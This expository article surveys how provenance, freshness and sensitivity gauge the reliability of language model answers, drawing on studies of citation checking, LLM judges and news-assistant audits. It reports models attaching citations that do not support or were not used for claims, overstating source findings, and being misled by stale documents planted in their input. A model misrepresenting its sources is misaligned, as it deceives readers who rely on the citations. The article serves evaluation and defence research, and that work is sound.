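# Provenance, freshness and sensitivity as measures of the reliability of language model outputs

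## What do provenance, freshness and sensitivity measure?

Provenance, freshness and sensitivity measure how far a person can rely on a particular answer from a language model. Provenance concerns where the answer's claims come from, freshness concerns whether the information behind them still holds, and sensitivity concerns whether the answer changes when someone alters the question in a way that should make no difference. All three are structural measures because they describe an answer's sources, its dates and its dependence on the input. Their main advantage is that a person can apply them without knowing the correct answer, since someone who knew it would rarely need to ask the model. Engineering standards grade the results of computer simulations in a similar way.

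The measures apply to claims, meaning single checkable statements. One paragraph of output may contain a dozen claims, some with a good source, some with an outdated one and some with none, so a single grade for the paragraph would hide most of what a reader needs to know.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

Given a question, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), selects one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Most products draw each token at random, weighted by these probabilities, which is called sampling. Two runs on the same question can therefore diverge at one token and end in different answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. Three attempts gave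 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because the birthday is in autumn. A developer can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token, but the model then gives the same answer each time, even if it is wrong.

A language model's answer draws on the model's weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training, and sometimes also on documents supplied in its input. An answer drawn from the weights alone is called parametric. The weights do not include a list of the texts that shaped them or any information published after the training data ended. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the model's input before the model writes its answer. The answer can cite those passages so that a reader can open them.

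However, a model given documents can still draw claims from its weights. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested six open models of modest size, all with retrieved passages in the input. Depending on the model, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could test came from the weights. Knowing that a system uses retrieval is therefore not enough to establish where any one claim came from.

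### Why fluent wording is a poor guide

Readers judge a text partly by its prose. This works tolerably well for human writing, because someone who writes precisely about a subject has usually studied it. But a language model can write precisely about things it hasn't learned, and *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical account of why. Grammar and spelling follow patterns that recur millions of times in the training text, so a model learns them almost perfectly. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so a model can't work it out if the date wasn't in the training text, but it can still write a grammatical sentence that gives a date.

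Their argument compares writing with an easier task, which is to sort plausible texts into valid ones and errors. Half the test cases are valid texts and half are errors chosen at random, and the model sorts them by whether it assigns a text more than a certain probability. For a model fresh from its first stage of training, on text free of errors, they prove that

err ≥ 2 · err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ

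where err is the share of generated texts that are errors, err_sort is the share of cases the model sorts wrongly, |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous texts, and δ is a measure of miscalibration that is normally small at this stage. For birthdays there are 364 wrong dates to each right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny. If the dates are missing from the training data, sorting is close to coin-flipping, err_sort approaches one half, and the bound approaches 1. A related result covers facts that the data do contain. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in training, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

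Later training reduces such errors but doesn't eliminate them. Kalai and colleagues report that three popular chatbots, when asked what "PGGB" stands for, confidently gave three different expansions, all of them wrong.

Explicit expressions of certainty are not much better than fluency as a sign that an answer is correct. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) put 7,494 multiple-choice questions to three models from 2024 in each of five languages and prompted them to include a phrase such as "I think" or "I am 100% sure". When the wording was strong, GPT-4o was wrong 15% of the time, the larger Llama 3.1 model 39% and the smaller one 49%. Each Llama model was about equally accurate whether its wording was weak, moderate or strong, though GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when its wording was strong. Numerical confidence can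 also be unreliable. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study of six models guessing a writer's age, the stated confidence of five models was either unrelated to correctness or higher when the model was wrong. The pattern may not hold beyond this one narrow task, but someone reading a single answer can't tell whether their question is of the same kind.

### What each measure records

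*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) notes that people increasingly use answers before anyone can verify every factual claim in them. Some outputs can't be verified even later. In *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, Vardi and Sedoc (2026) consider recommendations that may have no objectively correct answer, such as which of two options a firm should choose. They ask when someone is justified in relying on a specific recommendation, which is the kind of question that provenance, freshness and sensitivity help answer. They distinguish this from how confident the model is, whether the recommendation is correct and whether users trust it.

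**Provenance** is the document, tool result or training data behind a claim. Checking it means finding the source and seeing whether it supports the claim, meaning that a reader of the source would agree that the claim is stated there. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) argues for attaching the source to each claim as structured data that software can look up, because a model can make up a citation in running text as easily as any other sentence. For a tool result, the data would include which tool returned it and when. A false citation can then be detected because it leads either to nothing or to a document that does not support the claim. Finding that a source supports a claim does not establish citation faithfulness, which means that the model relied on the source rather than attaching it to an answer from memory.

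**Freshness** is whether the information behind a claim still holds when someone uses the answer. It is measured against a validity interval, the period during which a statement is true or a rule is in force. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) defines it as a function g(t), which equals 1 if the date t falls inside the interval and 0 if it falls outside. Freshness is therefore different from age, and a forty-year-old judgment can be fresh when a summary from last week is stale because the rule changed yesterday. Freshness also depends on the date that the question concerns. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) notes that an answer can quote a provision correctly and still be wrong because a newer document had replaced the quoted one by that date. The same answer would be right if the question concerned an earlier date, when the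 quoted provision was still in force.

**Sensitivity** is how much an answer changes under perturbations, which are deliberate changes to the input that should not affect the answer, such as rewording the question, changing its format or reordering the options. The idea has a precedent in metamorphic testing, which checks a program by comparing its outputs on related inputs. A tester may know that two outputs should match without knowing what either should be. Resampling is a simpler procedure that repeats the identical question, so only the model's randomness can change the answer. An answer may stay the same under resampling but change when the options are reordered, so results from the two procedures should be reported separately. High sensitivity counts against an answer. Low sensitivity is harder to interpret because a model can have a persistent error, which is a wrong answer it gives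 however the question is asked.

### Two things the measures are easily confused with

The word "provenance" has another use in discussions of AI. *Strengthening Information Integrity with Provenance for AI-Generated Text Using ‘Fuzzy Provenance’ Solutions*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, uses it to mean any verifiable sign of whether a person or a machine wrote a text, such as a watermark (a statistical pattern in the choice of words) or metadata under the C2PA standard. This is content provenance. A paraphrase can strip a watermark from machine-made text, and a forger can imitate one. Even a perfect watermark would only identify a legal memo as a machine's work, and readers would still have to ask where its claims came from. The same question applies to a memo by a human lawyer.

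The three measures can also be confused with benchmark scores, but they describe one output, whereas a benchmark average describes a model over a set of questions. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a preregistered evaluation found that commercial legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. From that range, a lawyer can learn that hallucinations are fairly common, but not whether a particular answer contains one. Averages can also mislead about the model itself. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than its GPT-5-mini. Yet o4-mini answers nearly every question and gets more than three quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer. Accuracy counts both a wrong answer and a refusal as zero, even though the difference matters greatly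 to someone about to act on the answer.

### A sourced and stable answer that is wrong

Law makes it easy to see how the measures can give different results, because legal rules have dates and courts publish their reasons. Since late 2022, courts have been sanctioning people for filings that cite authorities that do not exist or do not support the point. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) argues that, because of retrieval, legal AI now tends to cite real documents from the wrong period instead of inventing them.

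Suppose someone asks a model how US courts treat a federal agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. The model answers that courts must defer to the agency if its reading is reasonable, and cites a 2019 legal summary by the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which prepares briefings for members of Congress. The summary, *Has Judicial Deference to Agency Regulatory Interpretations Reached Its Final Auer?*, is genuine, and it states that a rule called the Chevron doctrine "generally requires courts to defer" when an agency has read an ambiguous statute reasonably. A strict checker might object that the answer omits "generally", but the summary otherwise fully supports the answer.

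The doctrine takes its name from a 1984 Supreme Court case and had two steps. A court first asked whether Congress had directly addressed the question. If it had not, or if the statute was ambiguous, the court had to accept the agency's interpretation as long as it was permissible, even if the judges would have read the statute differently. The Supreme Court overruled the doctrine on 28 June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Courts must now use their own judgment on whether an agency has acted within its authority, and may not defer simply because a statute is ambiguous.

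So the answer passes the support check but is false, and it may well pass a sensitivity check too. A model that has learned the old rule from four decades of legal writing can repeat it however the question is reworded. Agreement among those answers adds little evidence that the rule is current, because they all draw on the same weights. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) documents a comparable lag in Indian contract law. GPT-5.2, Meta AI and Perplexity did well on settled principles but much worse on questions that depended on a 2018 amendment, where they tended to give the earlier law. The study could not establish the cause.

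The training data of a model trained after mid-2024 probably included *Loper Bright*, but that gives only limited protection against error when the 2019 summary is in the model's input. Ahmed and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 genuine but outdated documents on medical questions it had answered correctly without them. A single such document turned 74 of 83 correct answers into wrong ones, even though the new answers had a source.

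Only the freshness check catches the error, and it does so with information from outside the cited document. The 2019 summary's sentence about Chevron fairly stated the rule that bound the lower courts until the Supreme Court overruled the doctrine on 28 June 2024, although the Court itself had not deferred to an agency under Chevron since 2016. A checker has to look for later documents to find the end of the validity interval. *Congressional Court Watcher* (2024), also published by CRS and dated 26 July 2024, reports the decision. A checker who asked only whether CRS is a reputable source would have missed the error.

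An answer can also fail all three checks and be true. *Chevron* upheld an Environmental Protection Agency regulation under the Clean Air Act. Suppose someone asks whether that result still stands, and a model with no documents answers that it does. It gives no source. Its training data ended in 2023, before the Court overruled *Chevron*, so a check of dates flags the answer as outdated. When the question is worded three different ways, the model answers yes twice and no once. The answer is still correct, because *Loper Bright* ended the method of deference but left earlier holdings in place, and the Court named the Clean Air Act holding of *Chevron* among them. Failing the checks is a reason to open the decision, where the official summary confirms the answer on its eighth page, rather than a reason to discard the answer.

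## Does the cited source support the claim?

The answer about Chevron deference passed a support check because the cited summary stated the rule. A person can check one citation by hand, but an AI agent's research report can contain dozens, so researchers automate the work. Software splits the output into claims, pairs each claim with its citation and fetches the cited page. Then a judge, usually another language model, assesses whether the page supports the claim. Choices at each step can raise or lower the final score.

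### Splitting, pairing, fetching and judging

A claim has to make sense on its own before anyone can check it against a source. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2023) set out an early standard for this check, called Attributable to Identified Sources. A statement s is attributable to a passage P if a typical reader would agree with the sentence "According to P, s". The sentence "He was 25 years old" can't be checked this way because it doesn't say who he was or when he was 25. A checker first has to use the context to rewrite it, for example as "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released". A passage that gives Harrison's birth date as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968 then supports the claim, although the reader has to work out his age from the dates.

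It is less clear how finely to split a text. Small pieces are easier to check, but they can lose a condition from the original sentence. If software shortens "the drug reduced deaths in patients over 65" to "the drug reduced deaths", a page about older patients no longer supports the claim, and the software caused the mismatch. *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig, 2026) lists the choice of unit as an open problem in the field.

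Pairing claims with sources is simple when every sentence has its own citation, but models often put a single citation at the end of a paragraph. The checker must then decide which earlier sentences that citation covers. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, apply it to all the uncited sentences before it in the passage. The checker may also be unable to fetch the page the model read, because the page is behind a paywall, blocks automated visitors or has since changed.

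The last step is a yes-or-no check, but a source can support a claim in several ways. Sarkar and colleagues wrote a short report for a fictional company, Acme, with the sentence "Total revenue reached $847.2 million", and asked four commercial systems for the company's revenue in that quarter. One repeated the figure. Another rounded it to "over $847 million", and a third wrote that "revenue" was $847.2 million, which assumes that revenue and total revenue are the same thing. All three answers pass a yes-or-no check. If the question is whether Acme is doing well, no sentence in the report answers it, and the model has to supply its own idea of what doing well means. Sarkar and colleagues propose labels such as quotation, paraphrase and deduction, so that readers can see which claims need a closer look. They have not yet tested whether people can apply the labels consistently.

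### Citation precision and recall

Researchers often summarise the verdicts with two numbers. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) credits both to ALCE, Gao and colleagues' 2023 benchmark for text with citations.

citation recall = claims that their citations support ÷ claims that need a citation

citation precision = citations that contribute support ÷ all citations

A claim that needs a citation but has none counts as a recall failure. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a judge first decides which sentences need a citation. Numbers and comparisons need one, but introductory phrases do not.

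Suppose an answer makes five claims that need a source. The first cites page A, which supports it. The second cites A, which supports it, and B, which is irrelevant. The third cites C and D, which each support half of it. The fourth cites only E, which is also irrelevant, and the fifth cites nothing. Three of the five claims are supported, so recall is 60%. Four of the six citations contribute support, so precision is 67%.

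A checker can also score each citation against its claim separately, as Onweller and colleagues do. C and D then both fail because neither contains the whole third claim. Only two of the six citations pass, so the same answer now scores 33%. Percentages from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the studies use the same counting method.

"Precision" and "recall" can also describe a model's choice of sources. Chaganti applies them this way by comparing the papers a model cites with those a human author cited on the same question. Even an answer whose claims are all supported can miss most of the relevant literature. In Chaganti's tests, a small model running on a laptop supported at most about 58% of its cited claims, but when it had to find its own sources, it cited only about 40% of the expected papers.

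### Links that work and facts that are missing

Onweller and colleagues of the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers tested 14 models in May 2026 and report using 130 research questions from two existing benchmarks. Each model could search the web and was told to write a report with citations in a set format. Software then applied three checks to each pair of claim and citation. The link check tested whether the page opened. For the relevance check, a language model assessed whether the page was on the same topic as the claim. The fact check tested whether the page supported the claim's specific facts, numbers and dates.

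A cited source can easily be relevant to a claim without supporting it. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) gives the example of a claim that the Taylor series is a finite sum, with a citation to a calculus textbook. The textbook discusses the Taylor series but defines it as an infinite sum.

| Model | Questions with a cited report | Link works | Page relevant | Facts supported |
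|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100.0% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
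| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were relevant, but only 39% to 77% of citations passed the fact check. The three open models mostly failed at an earlier stage, producing a cited report for at most 40% of the questions. The rates in the first column also suggest that the models may have answered fewer questions than the paper reports. With 130 questions, no whole number of successes gives 16.7% or 83.3%, whereas every rate in the column fits 30 questions or a multiple of 30.

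Onweller and colleagues also argue that models that cite more are less accurate, and contrast OpenAI's models with Anthropic's. The table supports this only weakly. Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 stand out, but GPT-5.2 scored as well as Sonnet 4.6 and better than two other Claude models.

A second experiment limited how many tool calls (searches and page requests) two of the models could make. The share of citations that passed the fact check fell as the limit rose:

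| Maximum tool calls | 2 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 100 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79% | 46% | 43% | 38% | 36% | 37% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | 74% | 69% | 61% | 62% | 59% | 58% |

GPT-5.4 lost 62 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 22, an average of 42 points, which the paper writes as "42%". Relative to their starting levels, GPT-5.4 lost 79% and Opus 4.6 lost 28%. Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout. The paper's explanation is that a model given more passages is more likely to mix up which fact came from which page.

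The direction of the result is fairly convincing, because it appears in both models and Opus 4.6 declines almost steadily. The size of the drop for GPT-5.4 is less certain, because nearly all of it happens at the first and last steps, and the paper doesn't give the number of citations behind each percentage. In the main comparison, frontier models made between 73 and 211 tool calls, and GPT-5.4 still passed 48% of the time, better than at any limit of 10 or more in the second experiment.

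### What a failed fact check means

Some of the claims that failed in these tables are not false. The judge failed a claim if the page contradicted it, left the matter uncertain or didn't mention it, so a true statement with the wrong page attached fails just as an invented one does. Both citations are useless to a reader who wants to verify the claim, but the two kinds of failure have different implications for whether to believe it.

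The pairing rule adds more failures. If a model writes three sentences from memory and a fourth from a web page, and cites the page at the end, the rule produces four pairs, and three of them may fail. The rule is defensible because a human reader might well assume that the citation covers all four sentences, but it makes a model's score depend partly on where the model places its citations.

Long pages may also have been cut off before the fact check. For the relevance check, the judge saw only the first 5,000 characters of a page, or roughly 800 words. The paper states no such limit for the fact check, which it describes only as a comparison with the retrieved content. If the limit did apply there, facts further down a long page would have counted as missing, and the true scores would be higher.

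The judge was a language model that the paper does not name. The researchers calibrated it by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand, but they do not report how often they agreed with it. Because the same judge applied the same rules to all 14 models, the large differences between models are more trustworthy than the absolute percentages.

### How accurate are automatic judges?

Other studies have compared such judges with people. Many report Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than guessing would produce.

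Judges do well when the evidence is short and the question is narrow. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), models had to back clinical claims with word-for-word quotations, and a judge decided whether each quotation supported its claim fully, partially or not at all. The judge agreed with one annotator on 91% of 70 pairs and with the other on 89%, while the two annotators agreed with each other on 91%. Whenever the judge disagreed with an annotator, the judge gave the stricter verdict. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of citation failures in models that search the web, reports kappas between 0.79 and 0.88 for GPT-4o-mini on five classification tasks.

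The results are worse when the judge has to trace a claim through a lot of material. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave a judge everything the writing agent had received and asked it to label what, if anything, was wrong with each of 50 sentences. The judge chose the same label as the human annotators 76% of the time (kappa 0.62). The annotators had a kappa of 0.71 with each other before a third person settled their disagreements, so part of the judge's disagreement with them comes from the difficulty of the task.

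Agreement between judges and human annotators also depends on the annotator. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three judges matched one annotator on 90% to 95% of claims and another on only 80% to 90%. GPT-5.2 rejected twelve claims that the second annotator had accepted, because it more readily treated borderline claims as overstatements. Two judges can each be consistent and still give the same report very different scores if one is stricter than the other.

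Adding a second judge helps less than one might expect. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 label 160 items that people had already labelled. The two models agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.83) but much less with the human labels (about 0.47 each). Their accuracy ranged from about 90% on one set of questions to about 60% on ExpertQA, so good results on one kind of text don't guarantee good results on another. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) argues on similar grounds against relying on a jury of models. If each judge applies a different threshold for support, a majority vote produces yet another threshold, and only a comparison with known correct labels shows whether it is right. Some benchmarks lack such labels. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* instead used six language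 models to label the relevance and factual support of 624 pairs, and they were not unanimous on 378 decisions.

Even a fairly accurate judge can mislead someone who looks at a single flagged citation. Suppose 80% of the citations in a report support their claims, and the judge is wrong about 10% of those citations and 10% of the rest. It will pass 74% of the citations and flag 26%, and almost a third of the flagged ones will be sound. The overall score is only six points too low, but deleting every flagged claim would remove many that their sources support.

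### Checks that need no judge

Ordinary software can check some parts of a citation exactly, such as whether a DOI (the permanent identifier of a published paper) resolves and whether a quotation appears in the cited document. These checks give the same result every time, and anyone can see why a citation failed. But they are narrower than a judge's assessment, because a paper can exist and contain the quotation word for word without supporting the claim next to it.

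In one small simulation, rules based on outward signs caught some fabricated citations but missed most of them. A scorer gave each citation 100 points and deducted some for its age, features of its web domain and wording typical of conspiracy sites. It accepted every citation that kept enough points. The test drew 100 citations from a pool that was half genuine and half fabricated. The scorer rejected 19 of the 52 fabricated citations and none of the genuine ones, so 33 of the 81 citations it accepted were fabricated. It often accepted invented health claims written in neutral language.

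These rates wouldn't hold for real outputs, because the same person made up the test's fabricated citations by hand and wrote some of the rules with obvious misinformation in mind. The scorer also didn't look up whether a source existed, which is the most useful thing a rule can do against fabrication. Even a lookup can wrongly flag a genuine source, because a page behind a paywall may look dead to an automated visitor. A checker should record such a case as unresolved.

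Rules and judges work well together. If a model has to supply a quotation with each claim, software can confirm that the quotation is real, and the judge only has to compare two short texts. *Verifiable by Construction* uses this arrangement, and its judge came close to human agreement. Hirsch and colleagues apply the same idea to the judge. Their software accepts a passage as evidence only if it appears word for word in the material, and otherwise prompts the judge to try again.

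### Newer systems and overstated claims

Later studies suggest that invented links have become rare in systems that search the web. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) examined conversations donated by users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and replayed some of them with models such as GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Only 1% to 2% of the cited links were invented, but the citation directly after a claim supported it in only 30% to 46% of cases. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14% to 53% of claims were supported only by search results that the answer didn't cite, and at least 15% to 20% had no support in anything the system had found. Claims with no support also scored lowest on a separate rating of factual accuracy. A judge made these decisions too, and agreed with people on 93% of a sample.

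A claim that fails the check may still rest on something the system read. Hirsch and colleagues traced such failures in AI-Q, an open research system from Nvidia in which several agents search, take notes and pass them to an "orchestrator" that writes the report. The orchestrator introduced about 85% of the errors in the final reports. Roughly 31% of its errors were statements that its notes didn't support, and the rest were citation mistakes, such as dropping a source or using a note that had no source. When the researchers told the orchestrator to avoid uncited notes and gave it original passages instead of summaries, citation recall rose by about five points.

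*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examines a subtler failure, in which the sources support part of a conclusion but not its full strength. One report concluded that building images from discrete tokens looked more promising than a design based on the image generator Stable Diffusion. It cited a paper on Emu3, a token-based model that beat SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, in human ratings. But the same paper shows Emu3 scoring lower than SDXL on an automated test. A judge that looked only for supporting evidence would find the human ratings and could miss that the conclusion was too strong.

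Their method therefore uses two agents to search the documents that the report cites, one for evidence that supports a claim and one for evidence that limits or contradicts it. A judge then rates the claim from 1 (no overstatement) to 5 (which covers outright fabrication). On the largest of four sets of questions, the share of claims that scored 3 or more was 27% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 29% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Scores of 5 were very rare for all of these systems. The exact shares are uncertain, because a human annotator flagged only 62% of the claims that the judge had flagged in a sample of 73, but the order of the systems was similar on all four sets.

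One likely cause is that the agents rarely opened the pages they cited. Luna opened 19% of them and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on extracts in the search results, which had a median length of 585 characters for Luna. Such an extract would seldom include a qualification from the body of a paper. When the researchers gave both models the full documents and told them to match their claims to the evidence, the share of claims scoring 3 or more fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Providing only the documents or only the instruction made much less difference.

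When Chaganti's small model was given 400 characters of each retrieved source, 45% of its cited claims were supported, compared with 58% when it was given 1,500 characters. This fits the decline that Onweller and colleagues observed, because an agent that searches more collects more sources but doesn't necessarily read more of each one.

### News answers

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) ran with the BBC, covers citations in answers to the kind of question that the public asks. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found a significant problem of some kind in 45% of answers and a significant problem with sources in 31%. The second figure includes answers with no sources at all, so it measures more than whether cited sources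 support the claims.

Gemini accounts for many of the significant sourcing problems, which appeared in 72% of its answers, against 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. It often credited a claim to the broadcaster but linked to a different organisation or gave no link. The test may have encouraged this, because every question began with a request to use the broadcaster's material where possible, and the EBU suggests that Gemini may have followed the request only in its wording. However, the other assistants received the same request and rarely did this.

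The percentages cover different kinds of error. Perplexity told the German broadcaster ARD that its news programme had described Viktor Orbán's rule as "authoritarian and illiberal", but the cited report doesn't contain that description. In another answer, Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's website about an alleged Nazi salute by Elon Musk and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, Musk had not made one. The Finnish broadcaster Yle used the term "ceremonial citations" for references that give an impression of research without supporting the text.

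The answers date from May and June 2025, and the assistants have changed since then. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with a significant problem of any kind had already fallen from 51% in the first round to 37% in the second. However, *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) reports that a Polish replication presented in January 2026 gave results close to the international ones. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 45% and 31% figures in July, when the underlying answers were more than a year old.

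Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* describes a smaller test in which the links were far worse than in the other studies. Every day for a month, Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, asked seven chatbots for the five main news events in Québec and a link to a specific article on each. Of the 839 links they returned, 311 led to an actual article, and 142 of those articles matched the chatbot's summary. The difference may come from the task, since a chatbot that must link to an article on a local story can't link to a better-known page instead.

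### When the source itself is the problem

A source can fully support a claim and still be unreliable. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left source quality out of their standard and recommended measuring it separately. In the news study, Perplexity based part of an answer about Tesla on a satirical column without saying so. ChatGPT and Copilot both cited a Czech website that the country's military intelligence service had identified as a source of Russian disinformation, according to Czech public radio. When asked how long Vladimir Putin has been president, Gemini cited only the Kremlin and a Russian embassy, which left out the constitutional changes that allowed him to stay in office. A reputable source can also be out of date, like the summary of the Chevron doctrine.

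A quotation check can show whether the quoted words appear in the source, but not whether the source is good evidence for the claim. When Radio France asked whether Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted one of the broadcaster's own programmes and added words that weren't in the transcript. Software could have caught the added words, but an exact quotation would have been no better as evidence because the programme was a comedy segment.

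Measures of source quality are still crude. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* found that assistants tend to cite websites with a higher Tranco rank than the average search result. It calls these sites more authoritative, but Tranco ranks sites by popularity. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey published in August 2026, found no benchmark that traces a claim all the way through its citation and the cited passage to the reliability of the source.

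Several supporting sources are stronger evidence than one only if they are independent. Suppose each of three sources has a 10% chance of being wrong about a fact. If they established the fact separately, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1%. If two copied the third, the chance is still 10%, even though the answer has three citations and each passes the support check.

Copying is common on the web, and assistants often draw on a small number of sites. In the donated conversations, the ten most frequent domains supplied 21% of ChatGPT's search results and 32% of Grok's. Of the 108 sources Radio-Canada counted in ChatGPT's answers to its questions, 58% were Wikipedia pages, which summarise other publications. To find out how many independent sources there are, a checker has to trace each one back to whoever first reported the fact, which isn't always possible. In the answer about the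 salute, Gemini credited a claim about Musk's appeal to extremist groups to a Wikipedia page. That page attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and gave one reference, a paywalled *Le Monde* article.

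## Did the model use the source it cites?

A citation can pass a support check even if the model answered from its weights and then attached a passage that happens to agree. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalization. In its example, a model is asked "What is the capital of Germany?" and given two documents, one stating that Berlin is the capital and the other praising Berlin's nightlife. The model may well know the answer already. If it writes "Berlin" from memory and cites the first document, the citation is correct and identical to the one it would give after reading the answer there. If it cites the nightlife document because it mentions Berlin, the citation is incorrect as well as post-rationalized.

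Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the cited document was in the model's input, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. Their definition adds the causal condition to the requirement of support. If a citation is faithful, changing the relevant information in the cited document should make the model either change its statement or get it from somewhere else, such as another document or its weights. Adding irrelevant documents should not change the citation if the answer stays the same.

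Whether the model used the page it cites matters little to a reader who opens the page and confirms the claim, because the page is evidence for the claim either way. It matters more when nobody opens the page. The citation suggests that the answer is based on the page, and so is likely to be right if the page is reliable. But if the model answered from memory, the page's reliability had no effect on whether the answer was right.

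Models cite documents for claims they make from memory. The four larger models that Abbas and colleagues tested gave a citation for between 89% and 100% of such claims, about the same share as for claims drawn from the passages. In their test no passage could support a claim from memory, so these citations were incorrect as well as unfaithful. Checking whether the cited passage supports the claim would have caught them, but this check would miss an unfaithful citation if the passage happened to confirm the claim.

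### The planting probe

Wallat and colleagues devised an experiment to test the prediction about irrelevant documents. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated it with a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. The model receives a question and five retrieved passages and must end every sentence of its answer with exactly one citation. Software then copies four consecutive words from one sentence of the answer and adds them to the end of a passage that the sentence did not cite. The model answers the same question again with the altered passage in its input. If the matching sentence now cites the altered passage, the citation counts as post-rationalized.

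One question was who plays the Joker in *Batman: The Dark Knight*. The model named Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, from an article about Ledger that mentions the role. Passage 4 was a plot summary of a Batman television episode and mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. Khan and Bhuyan added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of passage 4. The model gave the same answer but now cited passage 4, although passage 1 was still in its input and supported the claim.

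### The control without planted words

A count of moved citations is only meaningful if the citation would have stayed put without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore compare each result with a control, in which the model receives the same input minus those words:

attributable rate = P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | no words planted)

In the main version of the probe, the control rate is known in advance to be zero. Removing the four words restores the original input, and the model always took the most probable token, so it must repeat its original answer, which did not cite the passage for this claim. Another version replaced an uncited passage with one retrieved for a different question and planted the words there. The control for this version needed new runs, and without the planted words the models cited the unrelated passage in only 17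 of 7,625 cases.

| Questions | Citations that moved to a retrieved passage | Attributable rate | Attributable rate, unrelated passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 52 of 371 | 14.0% | 10.8% |
| QAMPARI | 29 of 319 | 9.1% | 4.4% |
| HAGRID | 64 of 433 | 14.8% | 7.6% |
| RAGTruth | 25 of 864 | 2.9% | 2.1% |

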